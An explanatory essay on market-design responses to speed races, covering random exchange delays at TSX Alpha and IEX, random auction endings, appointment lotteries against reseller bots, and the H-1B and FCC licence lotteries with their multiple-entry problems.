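TSX Alpha is a Canadian exchange owned by TMX Group, which also runs the much larger Toronto Stock Exchange. On 21 September 2015 TMX relaunched Alpha with a random delay of 1 to 3 milliseconds for traders taking a posted price. Traders posting a price could pay to be exempt. TMX also reversed the usual fees, so Alpha paid takers and charged posters. Regulators removed Alpha from the rule that makes brokers respect the best price on every exchange. Alpha's share of Canadian trading fell from just under 15% to about 4% in a week, then recovered to 8 or 9% by December.

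TMX meant the delay to protect posted prices from sniping, but the delay also warned trading firms about large orders from institutions such as pension funds. Suppose a fund wants to buy 4,000 shares and four exchanges each offer 1,000 at the best price. The fund's broker uses a program called a router to send an order to each exchange, timed to arrive together. If one order arrives early, firms on the other exchanges see the trade, guess that more buying is coming, and cancel their offers.

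A router can offset a fixed delay by sending its order to the slow exchange earlier, but it cannot do this with a random delay. If it sends the Alpha order one millisecond early, that order arrives between zero and two milliseconds after the others. If it sends it three milliseconds early, the order arrives up to two milliseconds before them. Sending it two milliseconds early leaves an error of up to one millisecond either way. If firms need 0.3 milliseconds to see a trade and cancel, the router beats them on all four exchanges only 30% of the time.

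The random part of the delay gave firms no extra guaranteed protection against sniping. They could count only on the one-millisecond minimum, which a fixed one-millisecond delay would also have given them.

Chen and colleagues used public trading records to find the effect on cancellations. Before the relaunch, about 15% of the shares on offer at Alpha disappeared without trading when orders large enough to use up the shares at the best price began to trade on any exchange. Afterwards, about two thirds did. Institutional trading on Alpha fell by half. Adverse selection fell by 0.6 cents a share on Alpha and rose by 0.3 cents on other exchanges, which were left with more of the large orders that move prices. Across the market, the spread widened by about 0.2 cents, from an average of roughly 3.5 cents.

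Anderson, Andrews and colleagues (2018) studied the same relaunch in *Speed Segmentation on Exchanges*, a Bank of Canada working paper, and found no material change in trading costs. Their comparison with similar American stocks gave weak evidence that costs had fallen by about 0.6 basis points from an average of 13.5.

The two studies differ mainly in their data. Chen and colleagues had data from four exchanges with more than 90% of Canadian trading, covering six months on each side of the relaunch. They inferred which trades belonged to one large order by grouping trades in the same direction that came within 30 milliseconds of each other. Anderson and colleagues had the regulator's records from every Canadian exchange, with a code for the trading desk behind each order, so they could identify small private investors directly. Their data covered a shorter period, July to December 2015,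 and they left out the month around the relaunch.

Anderson and colleagues object that the inference from public data works only if brokers kept splitting orders as before. But institutions that used Alpha heavily began splitting fewer of their orders across exchanges, and an institution that sends a whole order to Alpha can look like a private investor in the public record. The regulator's data also count against the idea that Alpha drew private investors away from the main exchanges. The main exchanges' share of private investors' trading rose from 68.6% to 76.3%, though part of that rise came from TMX closing another of its exchanges on the same day.

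Some of the disagreement about cost could come from averaging. Chen and colleagues found that spreads widened only in stocks where a single order often uses up the shares at the best price, by 0.3 to 0.45 cents. Anderson and colleagues divided their results by type of trader and type of exchange, so their averages could hide a loss in one group of stocks. But averaging can't explain why their average cost, if anything, fell. Anderson and colleagues have the better evidence on who traded where. On cost, the two results together suggest that any harm across the whole market was small and fell mostly on stocks with few shares on offer at the best price.

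Traders also adapted. Compared with institutions that seldom used Alpha, those that used it heavily had fill rates 4.8 percentage points higher and traded in larger amounts, but paid about 0.4 basis points more in spread.

### Why Alpha dropped the draw

In July 2023 Alpha replaced the random delay with a fixed delay of one millisecond. TSX (2023) explains that the random delay had limited traders' ability to buy all the shares available across Canadian exchanges at a given price. With the fixed delay, routers could hold back their orders to other exchanges by exactly one millisecond, so that all the orders arrived together.

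TSX measured how many of the shares that traders tried to buy or sell on Alpha were still available when their orders came out of the delay. The percentage that traded rose from 75% to 87% for institutions and from 86% to 91% for private investors. Private investors had less to gain because they usually want no more shares than one exchange can supply, so firms elsewhere get no early warning of their orders.

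On average, firms posting prices on Alpha lost more after each trade than they had before. TSX attributes this to prices moving against the firm after a larger share of trades; the moves were about the same size as before. The firms no longer had warning of large orders already trading elsewhere. They still had one millisecond to respond to public news, so they kept most of their protection against sniping.

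TSX describes the effect on the market as minimal, but its figures show that Alpha's portion of the shares available at the best Canadian prices fell from 11.7% to 10.5% in stocks above $1, and from 7.9% to 5.5% in cheaper ones. The comparison covers only a few months and has no control group, and TSX had an interest in presenting the change as a success. The improvement in filled orders is still convincing, because it is large and is what one would expect given the routing problem.

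### Spending on speed

Even a delay that protects posted prices may not end the spending on speed. Firms keep their spending on cables and computers secret, so Khapko and Zoican studied the question in a laboratory. In September 2019, 56 students at the University of Toronto played 32 rounds of a trading game, mostly in groups of three. In each round, the first student whose order arrived won 100 units of game money, unless a computer acting as the poster cancelled first, in which case nobody won. Each student had an allowance of 10 or 20 units to keep or spend on speed. The average delay was five seconds for a student who spent nothing, and between half a second and two seconds, depending on the group, for one who spent the whole allowance.

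| Delay | Share of allowance spent on speed |
|---|---|
| None | 75.0% |
| Fixed, for everyone | 75.1% |
| Random, for everyone | 71.1% |
| Fixed, for students only | 60.3% |
| Random, for students only | 58.7% |

A delay for everyone made no statistically significant difference to spending. A delay for students alone cut it by about a fifth, because the computer more often cancelled in time, but the students still had to beat one another to whatever prizes were left. The computer cancelled after a random time averaging five seconds, so the chance that the prize was still available after a fixed delay of *s* seconds was e^(−*s*/5), or 82% after one second and 37% after five. Yet Khapko and Zoican estimate that lengthening the delay from one second to five cut spending by only about 17%.

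Their theory predicted that a random delay for everyone would increase spending, since speed would be worth more to a trader whose rivals had drawn longer delays. The experiment did not support this, and in the simpler race above a random delay makes a small lead worth less. The experiment also differed from real exchanges in two ways that matter. Each student had one order per round, so nobody could improve their chances by sending copies. And a computer posted the prices, so the results don't show how much firms would spend to become fast enough to use a head start like Alpha's.

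### IEX since 2025

The best-known speed bump, IEX's, has spread to options, which are contracts to buy or sell a share at a set price by a set date. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American market regulator, approved the plan in September 2025. Citadel Securities, which handles about 30% of American options trading, went to court to stop it, but the appeals court rejected all its arguments on 29 May 2026. IEX Options opened on 2 October, according to OCC (2026), the company that clears American options trades.

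Firms that post options prices have more prices to keep up to date. American exchanges list about 11,000 stocks and 1.5 million options, and a change in one stock's price can make hundreds or thousands of options prices out of date at once, as Rosenbaum explains. These firms account for more than 99% of the orders and quotes on offer, so options traders have few alternatives if they withdraw.

Citadel Securities argued that the SEC had no real proof of latency arbitrage in options. The SEC had relied on letters from five firms that post options prices, on its own expertise and on its experience approving the same technology for stocks. InvestmentNews' *Citadel loses SEC fight as appeals court upholds IEX options trading speedbump* (2026) notes that the court had to defer to the agency as long as it acted reasonably. The judgment settles that the SEC could approve the design, but it is weak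 evidence of how well the design will work. Trading data from the new exchange should be more informative.

IEX had about 2% of American stock trading in 2017, when Chen and colleagues wrote. OCC puts IEX's share at just over 4% in the third quarter of 2026, or about 8.5% of on-exchange trading. Traders evidently find it useful, but a voluntary exchange of this size does not affect most of the speed race.

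A rule change could make it harder for slowed exchanges to attract orders. American brokers currently cannot ignore a better price on another exchange, even one with a speed bump. On 11 June 2026 the SEC proposed to abolish this requirement, according to Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Landmark Rollback of Core Regulation NMS Requirements* (2026). Brokers could then more easily avoid an exchange whose prices tended to vanish before an order arrived. The effect might be modest, since Alpha in Canada won back about half of its lost share without such protection. Brokers in both countries would still have a duty to seek good results for their clients.

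### Auctions that end at a random moment

A speed bump applies to each order as it arrives, but an auction has a deadline. A known deadline rewards people who bid just before it, because their rivals have no time to respond. If the closing time is random, bidders can't know when the last second will be.

If an auction ends at a random moment within a 30-second window, with every moment equally likely, a bidder who waits 27 seconds has a 90% chance of being too late. One who bids as the window opens is certain to be in time, but a rival who needs three seconds to respond has a 90% chance of doing so before the auction ends. With a fixed deadline, a bidder could bid just before the close and leave the rival no time to respond. Sending many copies of a bid doesn't help, because the exchange draws one closing time for the whole auction, not one for each message.

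A random closing time does not defeat a program that answers every bid immediately. If a person and a program keep outbidding each other, and the person takes three seconds each time, the program will be ahead at almost any moment the auction might stop. The person's best defense is to bid their maximum before the closing window opens, and a random closing time gives them a good reason to do so.

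Random closing times were already in use in seventeenth-century England, where sellers lit a short piece of candle and accepted bids until the flame went out. In 1662 the diarist Samuel Pepys watched the navy sell old ships this way and noticed that one man always managed to bid last. The man explained that he watched for the smoke to sink, which happens just before the flame dies. Polkadot, a blockchain network, gave bidders no such signal in auctions that it began in 2021. It let bidding run for a fixed period and only afterwards picked at random the moment at which the auction counted as having ended.

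Research on online auctions supports the view that fixed deadlines cause last-second bidding. eBay ended its auctions at a set time, while Amazon's former auction site kept extending an auction until ten minutes had passed without a bid. The economists Alvin Roth and Axel Ockenfels found much more late bidding on eBay, and their later laboratory experiment with Dan Ariely found the same difference. Ending an auction at random can shut out the person who would have paid most, and extending it avoids this. But extensions can prolong the bidding, which is awkward for a stock exchange that has to close.

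The London Stock Exchange's closing auction, which sets the official price of each share for the day, collects orders for five minutes and then matches them at a random moment in the following 30 seconds. The random ending is mainly meant to deter traders who place a large order to push up the expected price and plan to cancel it just before the end. With a fixed deadline, such a trader could cancel a millisecond before the match at almost no risk. With a random one, leaving the order in place for the first three seconds of the window carries a 10% chance of having to buy the shares. Cancelling before the window opens avoids that risk but gives other traders time to see that the order has gone.

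A random ending helps less against a trader who responds to news faster. News that arrives at an unpredictable time is about equally likely to fall in the last few microseconds before the match whether the deadline is fixed or random, and batching already makes that unlikely.

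## Lotteries in place of first come, first served

Campsites, concert tickets, trading cards, driving tests and visa interviews often go to whoever asks first, at a price well below what some people would pay. *How to Avoid Black Markets for Appointments with Online Booking Systems* (Hakimov, Heller and colleagues, 2021) reports black markets for appointments in many parts of the world. Resellers have sold appointments at American driving-licence offices, at Apple's repair desks in China, and at leading Chinese hospitals, where they charged up to 50 times the official price.

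### How resellers get past identity checks

Hakimov and colleagues explain how resellers get round offices that ask for a name and identity number at booking and check them on arrival. A reseller's program books every slot as soon as it appears, using invented names. When a customer pays, the program cancels one of those bookings, the slot reappears on the website, and the program immediately books it again in the customer's name, so the customer's documents match the booking. If the reseller can't find a buyer, nobody turns up. German consulates saw their calendars fill almost at once, and many of the people with bookings never came.

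The German Foreign Office added slots, gave some out by email and waited before releasing cancelled ones, but the resellers continued. Waiting doesn't help, because the office has to release the slot eventually and a program that watches the site all day will see it first. Unannounced release times make things worse for the same reason.

Even a ban on rebooking would not be enough to stop resellers. Hagenbach and Kübler (2021), in *Allocation of online appointments*, point out that a reseller who is always first to book can collect customers' details in advance and book in their real names. Applicants who learn that they can't get a slot themselves then have to go through the reseller. Laws have not worked well either. California banned the resale of driving-office appointments in 2019, and resellers responded that they were simply offering drivers a service.

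### Collecting requests and drawing lots

Hakimov and colleagues propose that the office collect requests over a fixed period, such as a day, and accept only one per identity. If there are enough slots at the end of the period, everyone gets one. Otherwise, a computer draws the winners at random. Applying faster within the period therefore gives no advantage. Cancelled slots go into the next draw instead of straight back onto the website, so a reseller can't cancel a slot booked under an invented name and immediately rebook it for a customer.

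Suppose 1,000 people want 100 places, and one of them runs a program that is faster than everybody else. Under first come, first served, the program takes all 100 places, and the other 999 people get nothing unless they pay. In a lottery with one entry per person, the program's operator has the same 10% chance of a place as everyone else.

The operator could still offer to enter the draw on other people's behalf. If 50 people accept, each has a 10% chance, the same as if they had applied themselves, so they have no reason to pay. Adding 1,000 invented names would bring the draw to 2,000 entries and cut everyone's chance to 5%, including the customers'. The invented names would win about 50 places, but the operator couldn't sell those places because the office turns away anyone whose documents don't match.

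This reasoning depends on the identity check at the appointment. Without it, the operator could enter thousands of invented names, win nearly every place and sell them all.

### Threatening to flood the draw

The operator could also use invented names as a threat, as Hakimov and colleagues show in an appendix. The operator names a price and announces that, if nobody buys, it will enter millions of fake names in the draw, leaving almost no real applicant with a place. Carrying out this threat costs the operator nothing, because it has no customers and so no sales to lose. If even one person buys, the operator has a reason to hold back, since fake entries would reduce that customer's chance of a place and the operator gets paid only if the customer gets one.

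The model therefore has two equilibria, situations in which nobody gains by changing only their own plan. In one, the operator stays out and everybody applies directly. In the other, the people who most want a place pay the operator, partly to prevent the flood, while the rest hope that somebody else will pay.

Because one sale is enough to stop the flood, the operator can't earn much. When applicants outnumber places, its expected revenue from a draw is at most 55% of the most that any applicant would pay for a place. It will stay out if its costs are higher than that, and Hakimov and colleagues consider lower costs unrealistic. They may be too optimistic. If the most that any applicant would pay for a visa interview is $500, the limit is $275 a draw, and running a program for a day could cost less than that.

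A refundable deposit solves the problem. If the office charges each winner £10 and returns it when they arrive, flooding a draw for 100 places would cost the operator about £1,000 in lost deposits each time. The threat is therefore no longer believable, and in the model the operator always stays out.

Deposits do much less to stop resellers under first come, first served. Hakimov and colleagues give an example in which 20 people compete for 15 slots, a slot is worth between 10 and 100 to each of them, and the deposit is 2. The reseller loses the deposit on every slot but sells about 14 of them at 28 each and still makes a profit of 259 after all costs.

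### The laboratory test

Hakimov and colleagues tested both systems on 240 people at the Technical University of Berlin, according to a 2019 draft of their paper. The 40 groups of six each had one reseller and five applicants. Every round had four slots and either three or five active applicants. A slot was worth a random amount between 50 and 100 points to each applicant. The reseller could stay out or pay 150 points to enter. A reseller who entered named a price and could then book slots or submit entries, including under invented names.

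Each group played 40 rounds, and the rule or the number of applicants changed every five rounds, so every combination came up twice. The table gives the results from the second time, when the players had already experienced all four combinations. It adjusts the gains in the five-applicant rounds because one person always had to miss out.

| Rule | Applicants for four slots | Resellers who entered | Average gain per applicant (points) |
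|---|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 5 | 79% | 37 |
| First come, first served | 3 | 47% | 55 |
| Draw | 5 | 20.5% | 69 |
| Draw | 3 | 7.5% | 74 |

Resellers made money on average only under first come, first served with five applicants, and their average profit was just 23 points a round. Under the lottery with five applicants, resellers entered in a total of 137 rounds and made a profit in two.

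The change of rule probably explains most of the difference in reseller entry. Every group used first come, first served before the lottery, so the resellers might have dropped out because they were tired of losing money. But 79% of them entered again when first come, first served returned halfway through the experiment.

Under first come, first served, the applicants also resisted the resellers in a way the model did not predict, refusing to buy in about a quarter of the cases where the price was below what the slot was worth to them. These refusals helped hold the resellers' profits to about a third of the predicted 70 points.

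The threat to flood the draw did not work in the laboratory. Under first come, first served, applicants were more likely to buy if the reseller had blocked all the slots in the previous round, but under the draw they were not. This is weak evidence about real resellers because the entry cost of 150 points was far above the 55 points that a reseller could have earned from the threat. Hakimov and colleagues had in effect ruled it out in advance.

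### The same river trips by draw and by race

American river permits allow a comparison outside the laboratory because permits for the same trips are allocated both by lottery and first come, first served. The federal booking site Recreation.gov holds a lottery each winter for permits on nine rivers. Winners who don't confirm in time lose their permits, and the site releases these on an announced date to whoever books first. *Online Reservation Systems, Buying Frenzies and Equitable Access to Public Lands* (Hughes, 2026) compares the two groups of permit holders for the 2019 and 2020 seasons.

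People who won the race lived in zip codes where the median household income was about $3,000, or 4%, higher than in the lottery winners' zip codes. The gap grew with the number of page views during the release. Hughes also estimated how much people valued each trip and found that, under the race, the richest quarter of zip codes received 25% more value than the poorest quarter.

Rangers check the trip leader's identity and there is no resale market, so resellers can't explain these gaps. Hughes thinks the most likely cause is that crowded online sales discourage people with lower incomes from taking part and make those who do less likely to succeed, for instance because they are at work when the sale opens. The income figures describe neighborhoods, not individuals, and a 4% gap is modest.

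The data also predate the AI tools that made it easy to write a booking program. In *The US Built a Site to Ensure Fair Access to Public Lands* (2026), WIRED followed a web developer who used several programs to try to book cancelled permits as they were released. Within seconds the programs held four, including two for the Middle Fork of the Salmon River in Idaho, where the odds of drawing a desirable permit are about 2%. A friend clicking by hand at the same moment got nothing. One test doesn't show how common such programs are, and WIRED found little sign of resale so far.

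Recreation.gov's lottery protects a permit only until its holder gives it up. On the Selway River, managers began in 2025 to release cancelled permits immediately instead of at random times. According to Blackford, in *Lets talk a'bot it*, one permit holder then tried to pass a trip to a friend by cancelling it, much as a reseller would. A second draw for unclaimed and cancelled permits would end the race to book them. In June 2026, US senator Heinrich (2026) instead asked the Forest Service to prohibit bots on the site. Such a ban works only as well as the site can recognize bots, and the company that runs Recreation.gov already had a contractual duty to detect and suppress them.

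### Waiting, need and repeated losses

A lottery allocates places regardless of how much each applicant wants or needs one. In the Berlin experiment, Hakimov and colleagues ranked the five applicants in each round from 1, for the person who valued a slot most, to 5. Pure chance would give the winners an average rank of 3. In rounds where only two people got slots, the average was 3.1 under the lottery. It was 2.1 under first come, first served, because the reseller's price had put off applicants who valued a slot less. When four of the five got slots, the averages under the two systems differed little.

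What people will pay depends on their wealth as well as their need, so price is a poor way to allocate visas or medical appointments. An office can hold a separate draw for urgent cases or give urgent applicants extra tickets, but then people have a reason to exaggerate their urgency, and someone has to judge their claims.

Waiting a day for the result hardly matters when the appointment is weeks away, though it can leave a slot empty if somebody cancels the evening before. Repeated losses are a bigger problem. If each draw gives a person a 10% chance, 35% of people will still have nothing after ten draws and 12% after twenty. Hakimov and colleagues suggest giving each person one ticket for every period they have waited. This helps the unlucky, but it also gives people a reason to join before they need anything. Stockholm's waiting list for rental apartments is an extreme case. The wait has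 reached 20 years, and parents sign up their newborns.

A lottery can't satisfy the losers when demand far exceeds supply. In a 2022 survey of boaters reported by The Colorado Sun, between 64% and 81% of respondents, depending on the river, called their chances of a permit unacceptable. Only about 1,300 of the 30,000 people contacted replied, and frustrated boaters were probably more likely to reply.

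Hagenbach and Kübler tried to reduce these drawbacks in a proposal for French prefectures, the local offices where foreigners apply for or renew residence permits. A foreigner who can't get an appointment may lose the right to stay in the country. The proposal is to collect requests for a week, which gives everyone time to log in but still produces an answer fairly soon. Applicants could rank the times that suit them. The computer would then draw applicants one by one and give each the highest-ranked time that was still free.

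Their design would also give unsuccessful applicants proof that they had tried. French applicants who can't get an appointment sometimes have to ask a court for one, and they need to show that they tried for several weeks. The prefecture would also learn how many people want appointments, which is hard to tell when the website records only successful bookings. Hagenbach and Kübler warn that officials could misuse the list of requests to sort applicants before the draw.

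### Higher prices and named tickets

A seller can also remove the reseller's profit by raising the price. If 1,000 people want 100 concert tickets, the seller can raise the price until only 100 still want to buy. A fast program then gains nothing by buying first, because nobody will pay more than the official price. The extra money goes to the seller, but poorer fans can't afford to come.

Many performers don't want to charge market prices. Courty's *How to Get Rid of Ticket Bots?* proposes that they sell tickets at a low price by lottery, print a name on each ticket and check identity at the door. Someone who can't attend returns the ticket to the organizer, who offers it at random to people who lost the first draw, for no more than the original price. The second draw has to be random too, because otherwise a ticket holder could privately take money from a particular buyer and arrange for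 that person to get the returned ticket. Courty would let artists choose between this system and market prices, or use both for one concert, with the best seats sold at market price and the rest by lottery.

Checking every name is slow at a large venue, so Hakimov and colleagues doubt that their system would work for concerts and major sports events, according to the American Economic Association. Hagenbach and Kübler give the Olympic Games and the football World Cup as examples. Organizers often allocate tickets by lottery but can't always check identities at the gate, so resellers flood the draw with entries and sell what they win.

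Nobody checks who opens a packet of trading cards, so some Target stores in the United States open the packaging at the till. This makes the cards much harder to resell but disappoints collectors who want sealed packs.

### Sellers and parks that have switched

In August 2026, Walmart began selling Pokémon trading cards by lottery instead of first come, first served. The cards had been scarce since late 2024, and bots were buying up new stock before ordinary customers could load the page. *Pokémon TCG Debacle Is So Bad Walmart Is Resorting To A Lottery* (Walker, 2026) reports that customers with a Walmart account enter during a set period, and Walmart then picks winners at random and charges them automatically. Entrants can't withdraw before the draw and may not be able to return the cards.

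Walmart's draw removes the advantage of speed but does little to prevent resale, since winners can sell the packs to anyone. A reseller with many accounts would also have many chances to win, and Walmart's main defense is a promise to remove suspicious entries. Walker, writing at the launch before there were results, thought the draw was fairer than the price increases at GameStop and Target. Similar draws are already common in Japan.

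California State Parks began a trial draw at Mount Tamalpais in 2023 and has since announced drawings at three more campgrounds. It wanted to give more visitors a chance at the most popular sites, and does not mention bots. One group of cabins received more than 100,000 entries, which shows that people will use a draw but not that a draw keeps resellers out.

Most responses to booking programs still rely on bans, detection or tighter identity rules, as DVSA's did for driving tests. AI agents make detection harder. Canada's *Globe and Mail* recently tested an AI bot on high-demand bookings and found that it could easily get a slot as soon as one opened. Keiwan Wind, who studies information systems at McMaster University, told Isaacs (2026), in *The AI in the line*, that there is no good evidence yet of how many people use AI this way, but that people can now do by describing the task what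 used to require a programmer. Wind expects agents to learn to vary their timing and spread requests across accounts so that they look like many separate people.

Wind also argues that an agent helping one person use a website may be legitimate, and that it matters more whom the agent acts for and how much that person or firm ends up with. A draw with one entry per person fits this view well. An agent that enters once for its owner has the same chance as someone who fills in the form by hand, so the office needs to know how many people are behind the entries but not which entries came from software.

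## Multiple entries and the cost of cheap applications

Unless the organizer can tell how many people are behind the entries, a draw moves competition from speed to volume.

### How many entries pay

Suppose a prize is worth *V* and each entry costs *c* in fees, time and computing. With *n* entries in the draw, each has a 1/*n* chance of winning and is worth *V*/*n* on average. Entering is profitable as long as *V*/*n* is more than *c*, so people keep entering until *n* nears *V*/*c*. Their total spending, *n* × *c*, is then close to the value of the prize. A £100 prize attracts about 100 entries if each costs £1, and about 10,000 if each costs a penny. Total spending is about £100 either way, so cheaper applications don't reduce the waste, and the organizer has more of them to process.

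This assumes many separate entrants. A person who already holds *x* of the *n* entries gains only about *V*(*n* − *x*)/*n*² from one more, because the new entry lowers the chances of their other entries. If *m* people can each enter as often as they like at the same cost, they spend *V*(*m* − 1)/*m* in total, which is half the prize for two people and 90% of it for ten.

In the earlier example, 1,000 people wanted 100 places. Suppose now that nobody checks identities, a place resells for £100, and entering an invented name costs £1. The places are worth £10,000 in total, so adding entries is profitable until there are about 10,000. If resellers add 9,000 entries to the 1,000 honest ones, they spend £9,000 to win about 90 places worth £9,000, and each honest applicant's chance falls from 10% to 1%. A single reseller with no rivals would make the most profit, about £4,700, by adding about 2,160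 entries and winning about 68 places. Honest applicants are therefore worse off when resellers compete, because competing resellers add more entries.

The same arithmetic applies to duplicate orders on exchanges with random delays, and to grant and job applications now that AI can write them.

### The H-1B lottery

American employers use the H-1B visa to hire foreign workers for jobs that need a degree. Congress allows 65,000 new ones a year, plus 20,000 for people with an American master's degree or higher. The law requires the visas to be issued in the order employers file their petitions, but so many petitions used to arrive at once that US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS) chose among them by lottery.

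Until 2020, an employer had to prepare a full petition before knowing whether it would win a place. USCIS then introduced a $10 online registration that asked for a few basic facts. Employers liked it, and it spared USCIS from handling hundreds of thousands of paper files, but it also made entering the lottery very cheap.

| Draw | Registrations | People | People with more than one registration |
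|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 274,237 | 253,331 | 13,443 |
| 2021 | 308,613 | 235,720 | 25,654 |
| 2022 | 483,927 | 357,222 | 49,739 |
| 2023 | 780,884 | about 446,000 | about 96,000 |
| 2024 | 470,342 | about 444,000 | about 20,000 |
| 2025 | 343,981 | about 339,000 | about 3,000 |
| 2026 | 211,600 | – | – |

The first three rows come from a proposal DHS published in the Federal Register in October 2023. The later totals come from DHS, the law firm Ogletree Deakins and SHRM, an association of human-resources professionals. The rounded figures are estimates calculated from published totals and averages. The totals from 2024 on exclude invalid registrations. Excluding them from the 2023 total would lower it to about 759,000. The 2026 total is preliminary.

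Any number of companies could register the same worker for the H-1B lottery, and each registration was a separate entry. In the 2022 draw, USCIS selected 26% of the people with one registration, 41% of those with two, 55% of those with three and 97% of those with ten or more. Ten registrations cost $100. The largest number for one person rose from 18 in 2020 to 41 in 2021 and 83 in 2022.

Some of these people had several real job offers. But DHS also describes a group of 13 companies that registered nearly the same list of people in each of the first three years. In 2022 they paid about $71,000 to submit 7,121 registrations, and their workers had 14 or 15 registrations each on average. USCIS selected 2,510 of the registrations, and the companies filed 107 petitions. Most of the selections would have gone unused even if every job had been real, because a worker needs only one petition. But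 each company had registered more than 500 people, and nearly all of them must have been selected at least once, so the group should have filed several hundred petitions if the jobs were real.

The chance of selection with a single registration fell from 45% in 2020 to 26% in 2022, mostly because more people were in the draw. Multiple registrations also hurt people with only one, but to a lesser extent. If USCIS had drawn the same number of people in 2022 with one registration each, everyone would have had a chance of about 30%.

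DHS first tried requiring every registrant, before the 2022 draw, to certify that the job offer was real and that it had not worked with others to raise a worker's chances. Registrations for people with more than one still rose from 98,547 in 2021 to 176,444 in 2022 and 408,891 in 2023. USCIS blamed several dozen small technology companies for the 2023 figure, according to SHRM, but that figure also includes registrations for some people with several genuine offers.

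### Drawing people instead of registrations

Since 4 March 2024, under a rule issued by DHS (2024), each person enters the USCIS draw once, however many companies register them. If USCIS selects that person, every company that registered them may file a petition, so a worker with three real offers can choose among them. Each registration must include the number of a valid passport or travel document, and nobody may be registered under more than one.

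Valid registrations fell from about 759,000 in 2023 to 470,342 in 2024, while the number of people registered hardly changed. The registration fee stayed at $10, so it can't explain the drop. DHS investigations of suspect companies may have deterred some of them, but the rule had made extra registrations useless whether or not anyone got caught. By 2025 there were 1.01 registrations per person.

The later years are harder to interpret. The fee rose from $10 to $215 before the 2025 draw, and the number of people registered fell by almost a quarter. A higher fee would discourage employers who registered workers they might never hire, but $215 is small next to the other costs of hiring someone, so the increase may not account for the whole fall.

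### The weighted draw of 2026

On 27 February 2026, DHS replaced equal chances with a weighted lottery. DHS's *Weighted Selection Process for Registrants and Petitioners* (2025) gives each person one to four entries, depending on how the offered wage compares with local wages for the same occupation. The four wage levels start at roughly the 17th, 34th, 50th and 67th percentiles of those local wages. If one entry gives a 15% chance, two give about 28%, three about 39% and four about 48%.

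DHS argued in the Federal Register (2025) that a purely random draw did not serve a program meant for highly skilled workers. A previous administration's rule would have ranked applicants strictly by wage level, but a court struck it down in 2021 because DHS had issued it improperly.

Employers can now improve a worker's chances by offering a higher salary. Unlike money spent on duplicate registrations, the raise goes to the worker. DHS accepts that some employers will raise offers for this reason, and treats the raise as a sign of how much they value the worker. Employers can also improve the odds without paying more by describing the job differently. The same salary can count as wage level one in an expensive city and level four in a cheap one, so an employer gains by listing the job in the cheaper city or under a lower-paid occupation. Commenters warned DHS that employers might do either.

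The first weighted draw brought 211,600 registrations, 38.5% fewer than the year before. Almost all of the drop must have come from employers registering fewer people, because multiple registrations had nearly disappeared a year earlier. USCIS, however, said the drop showed that the days of abuse were over, according to the Miami Herald. SHRM reports that 17.7% of those selected were at the lowest wage level, and that 71.5% had American advanced degrees, up from 57%.

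Another fee probably explains much of this. From 21 September 2025, the government charged $100,000 for certain new H-1B petitions, mainly for workers outside the United States. A federal court struck the fee down on 8 June 2026, after the draw (Ogletree Deakins 2026). *Analyzing the FY 2027 Lottery Data* (2026), by the law firm Adams and Reese, attributes the change in employers' behavior to both the fee and the weighting. The increase in advanced degrees looks more like an effect of the fee, because the weights depend on wages, not degrees, and many graduates of American universities were already in the country and so avoided the fee.

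The $215 fee reduces the number of entries by raising the cost of each one, *c*, and a fee that only winners pay reduces it by lowering the value of the prize, *V*. On 25 August 2026, DHS proposed a fee of $103,265 on every petition that counts toward the cap (*Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions*, 2026). If adopted, it could apply from April 2027. Few employers would pay that much for an ordinary hire, so USCIS might receive too few registrations to need a draw.

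### Cellular licences

H-1B winners can't sell their places to other workers. But in the 1980s, the US government held lotteries for the right to run a mobile phone network, and winners could sell that right.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses the use of radio frequencies, long held hearings to decide which applicant would best serve the public. According to Hazlett's *Assigning Property Rights to Radio Spectrum Users*, lotteries replaced hearings in 1981, and Congress did not allow auctions until 1993, although economists had recommended them since the 1950s. Hazlett attributes the delay in allowing auctions partly to regulators' interest in keeping their influence over broadcasters.

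The FCC awarded licences through hearings in the 30 largest cities and by lottery in the rest of the country. Entering a lottery cost little, and the FCC received close to 400,000 applications for several hundred licences. Firms known as application mills sold near-identical paperwork to members of the public who had no plans to run a phone company. Winners could resell their licences. In 1989 a group of dentists won the licence for Cape Cod, Massachusetts, and sold it to the phone company Southwestern Bell for about $41 million.

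Phone companies bought up the licences they wanted, so the lottery mainly decided who got paid and had little influence on who eventually ran the networks. Even at $500 each, 400,000 applications would have cost $200 million to prepare, and nobody learned anything useful from them. The FCC later calculated that awarding a licence took about two years by hearing, a little over a year by lottery and under eight months by auction. But after a lottery, a company that wanted a regional network had to negotiate with one winner after another.

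Extra applications give no advantage in an auction, because the highest bid wins regardless of how many others there are. The licence's value goes to the government instead of to application mills and lottery winners. By one rule of thumb, American auctions had prevented $17 billion in losses by about 2009. Auctions suit radio licences because the company willing to pay most is usually the one that expects to make most use of the frequencies. That is much less true of visa interviews and medical appointments.

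### What each remedy costs

| Remedy | Effect on someone who enters many times | Cost to honest entrants |
|---|---|---|
| Entry fee | Pays for every entry | Losers pay too, and poorer people may stay away |
| Deposit from winners | Loses a deposit on every place won under a false name | Need to have the money ready |
| Limit per customer | Needs more accounts | Families and groups may not get enough |
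| Penalty | Risks a fine or a ban | Innocent people may have to defend themselves |
| One entry per verified person | Needs other real people to take part | Give up personal data, and some lack the right documents |

Honest applicants have to pay an entry fee as well as resellers. In the example of 100 places and 1,000 honest applicants, the first invented name has about a 10% chance of winning a place worth £100, so the fee has to be about £10 to keep resellers out completely. That fee also takes the whole expected gain of an honest applicant who values a place at £100. A refundable deposit avoids this problem because it costs honest applicants almost nothing.

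A moderate fee may not be enough when the prize is valuable. Under the old H-1B rules, raising the fee to $215 would have increased the price of ten registrations from $100 to $2,150. The median H-1B salary in 2024 was $106,000 for computing and mathematics jobs at the second wage level. An employer willing to pay that might well have spent another $2,000 to raise a worker's chance of selection from 26% to 97%.

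A penalty raises the expected cost of a false entry by the size of the fine times the chance of getting caught. A large fine therefore deters little if the chance of enforcement is tiny, which may be why the 2022 declaration failed. Enforcement is also slow, and DHS said in 2023 that the time it took to pursue offenders was a reason to change the draw itself.

A limit per customer works only if the seller knows who its customers are. Some sellers might favor accounts with a long history, but this puts newcomers at a disadvantage. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) cites an analysis by Friedman and Resnick in which everyone has to distrust newcomers, including honest ones, when people can easily replace their identities.

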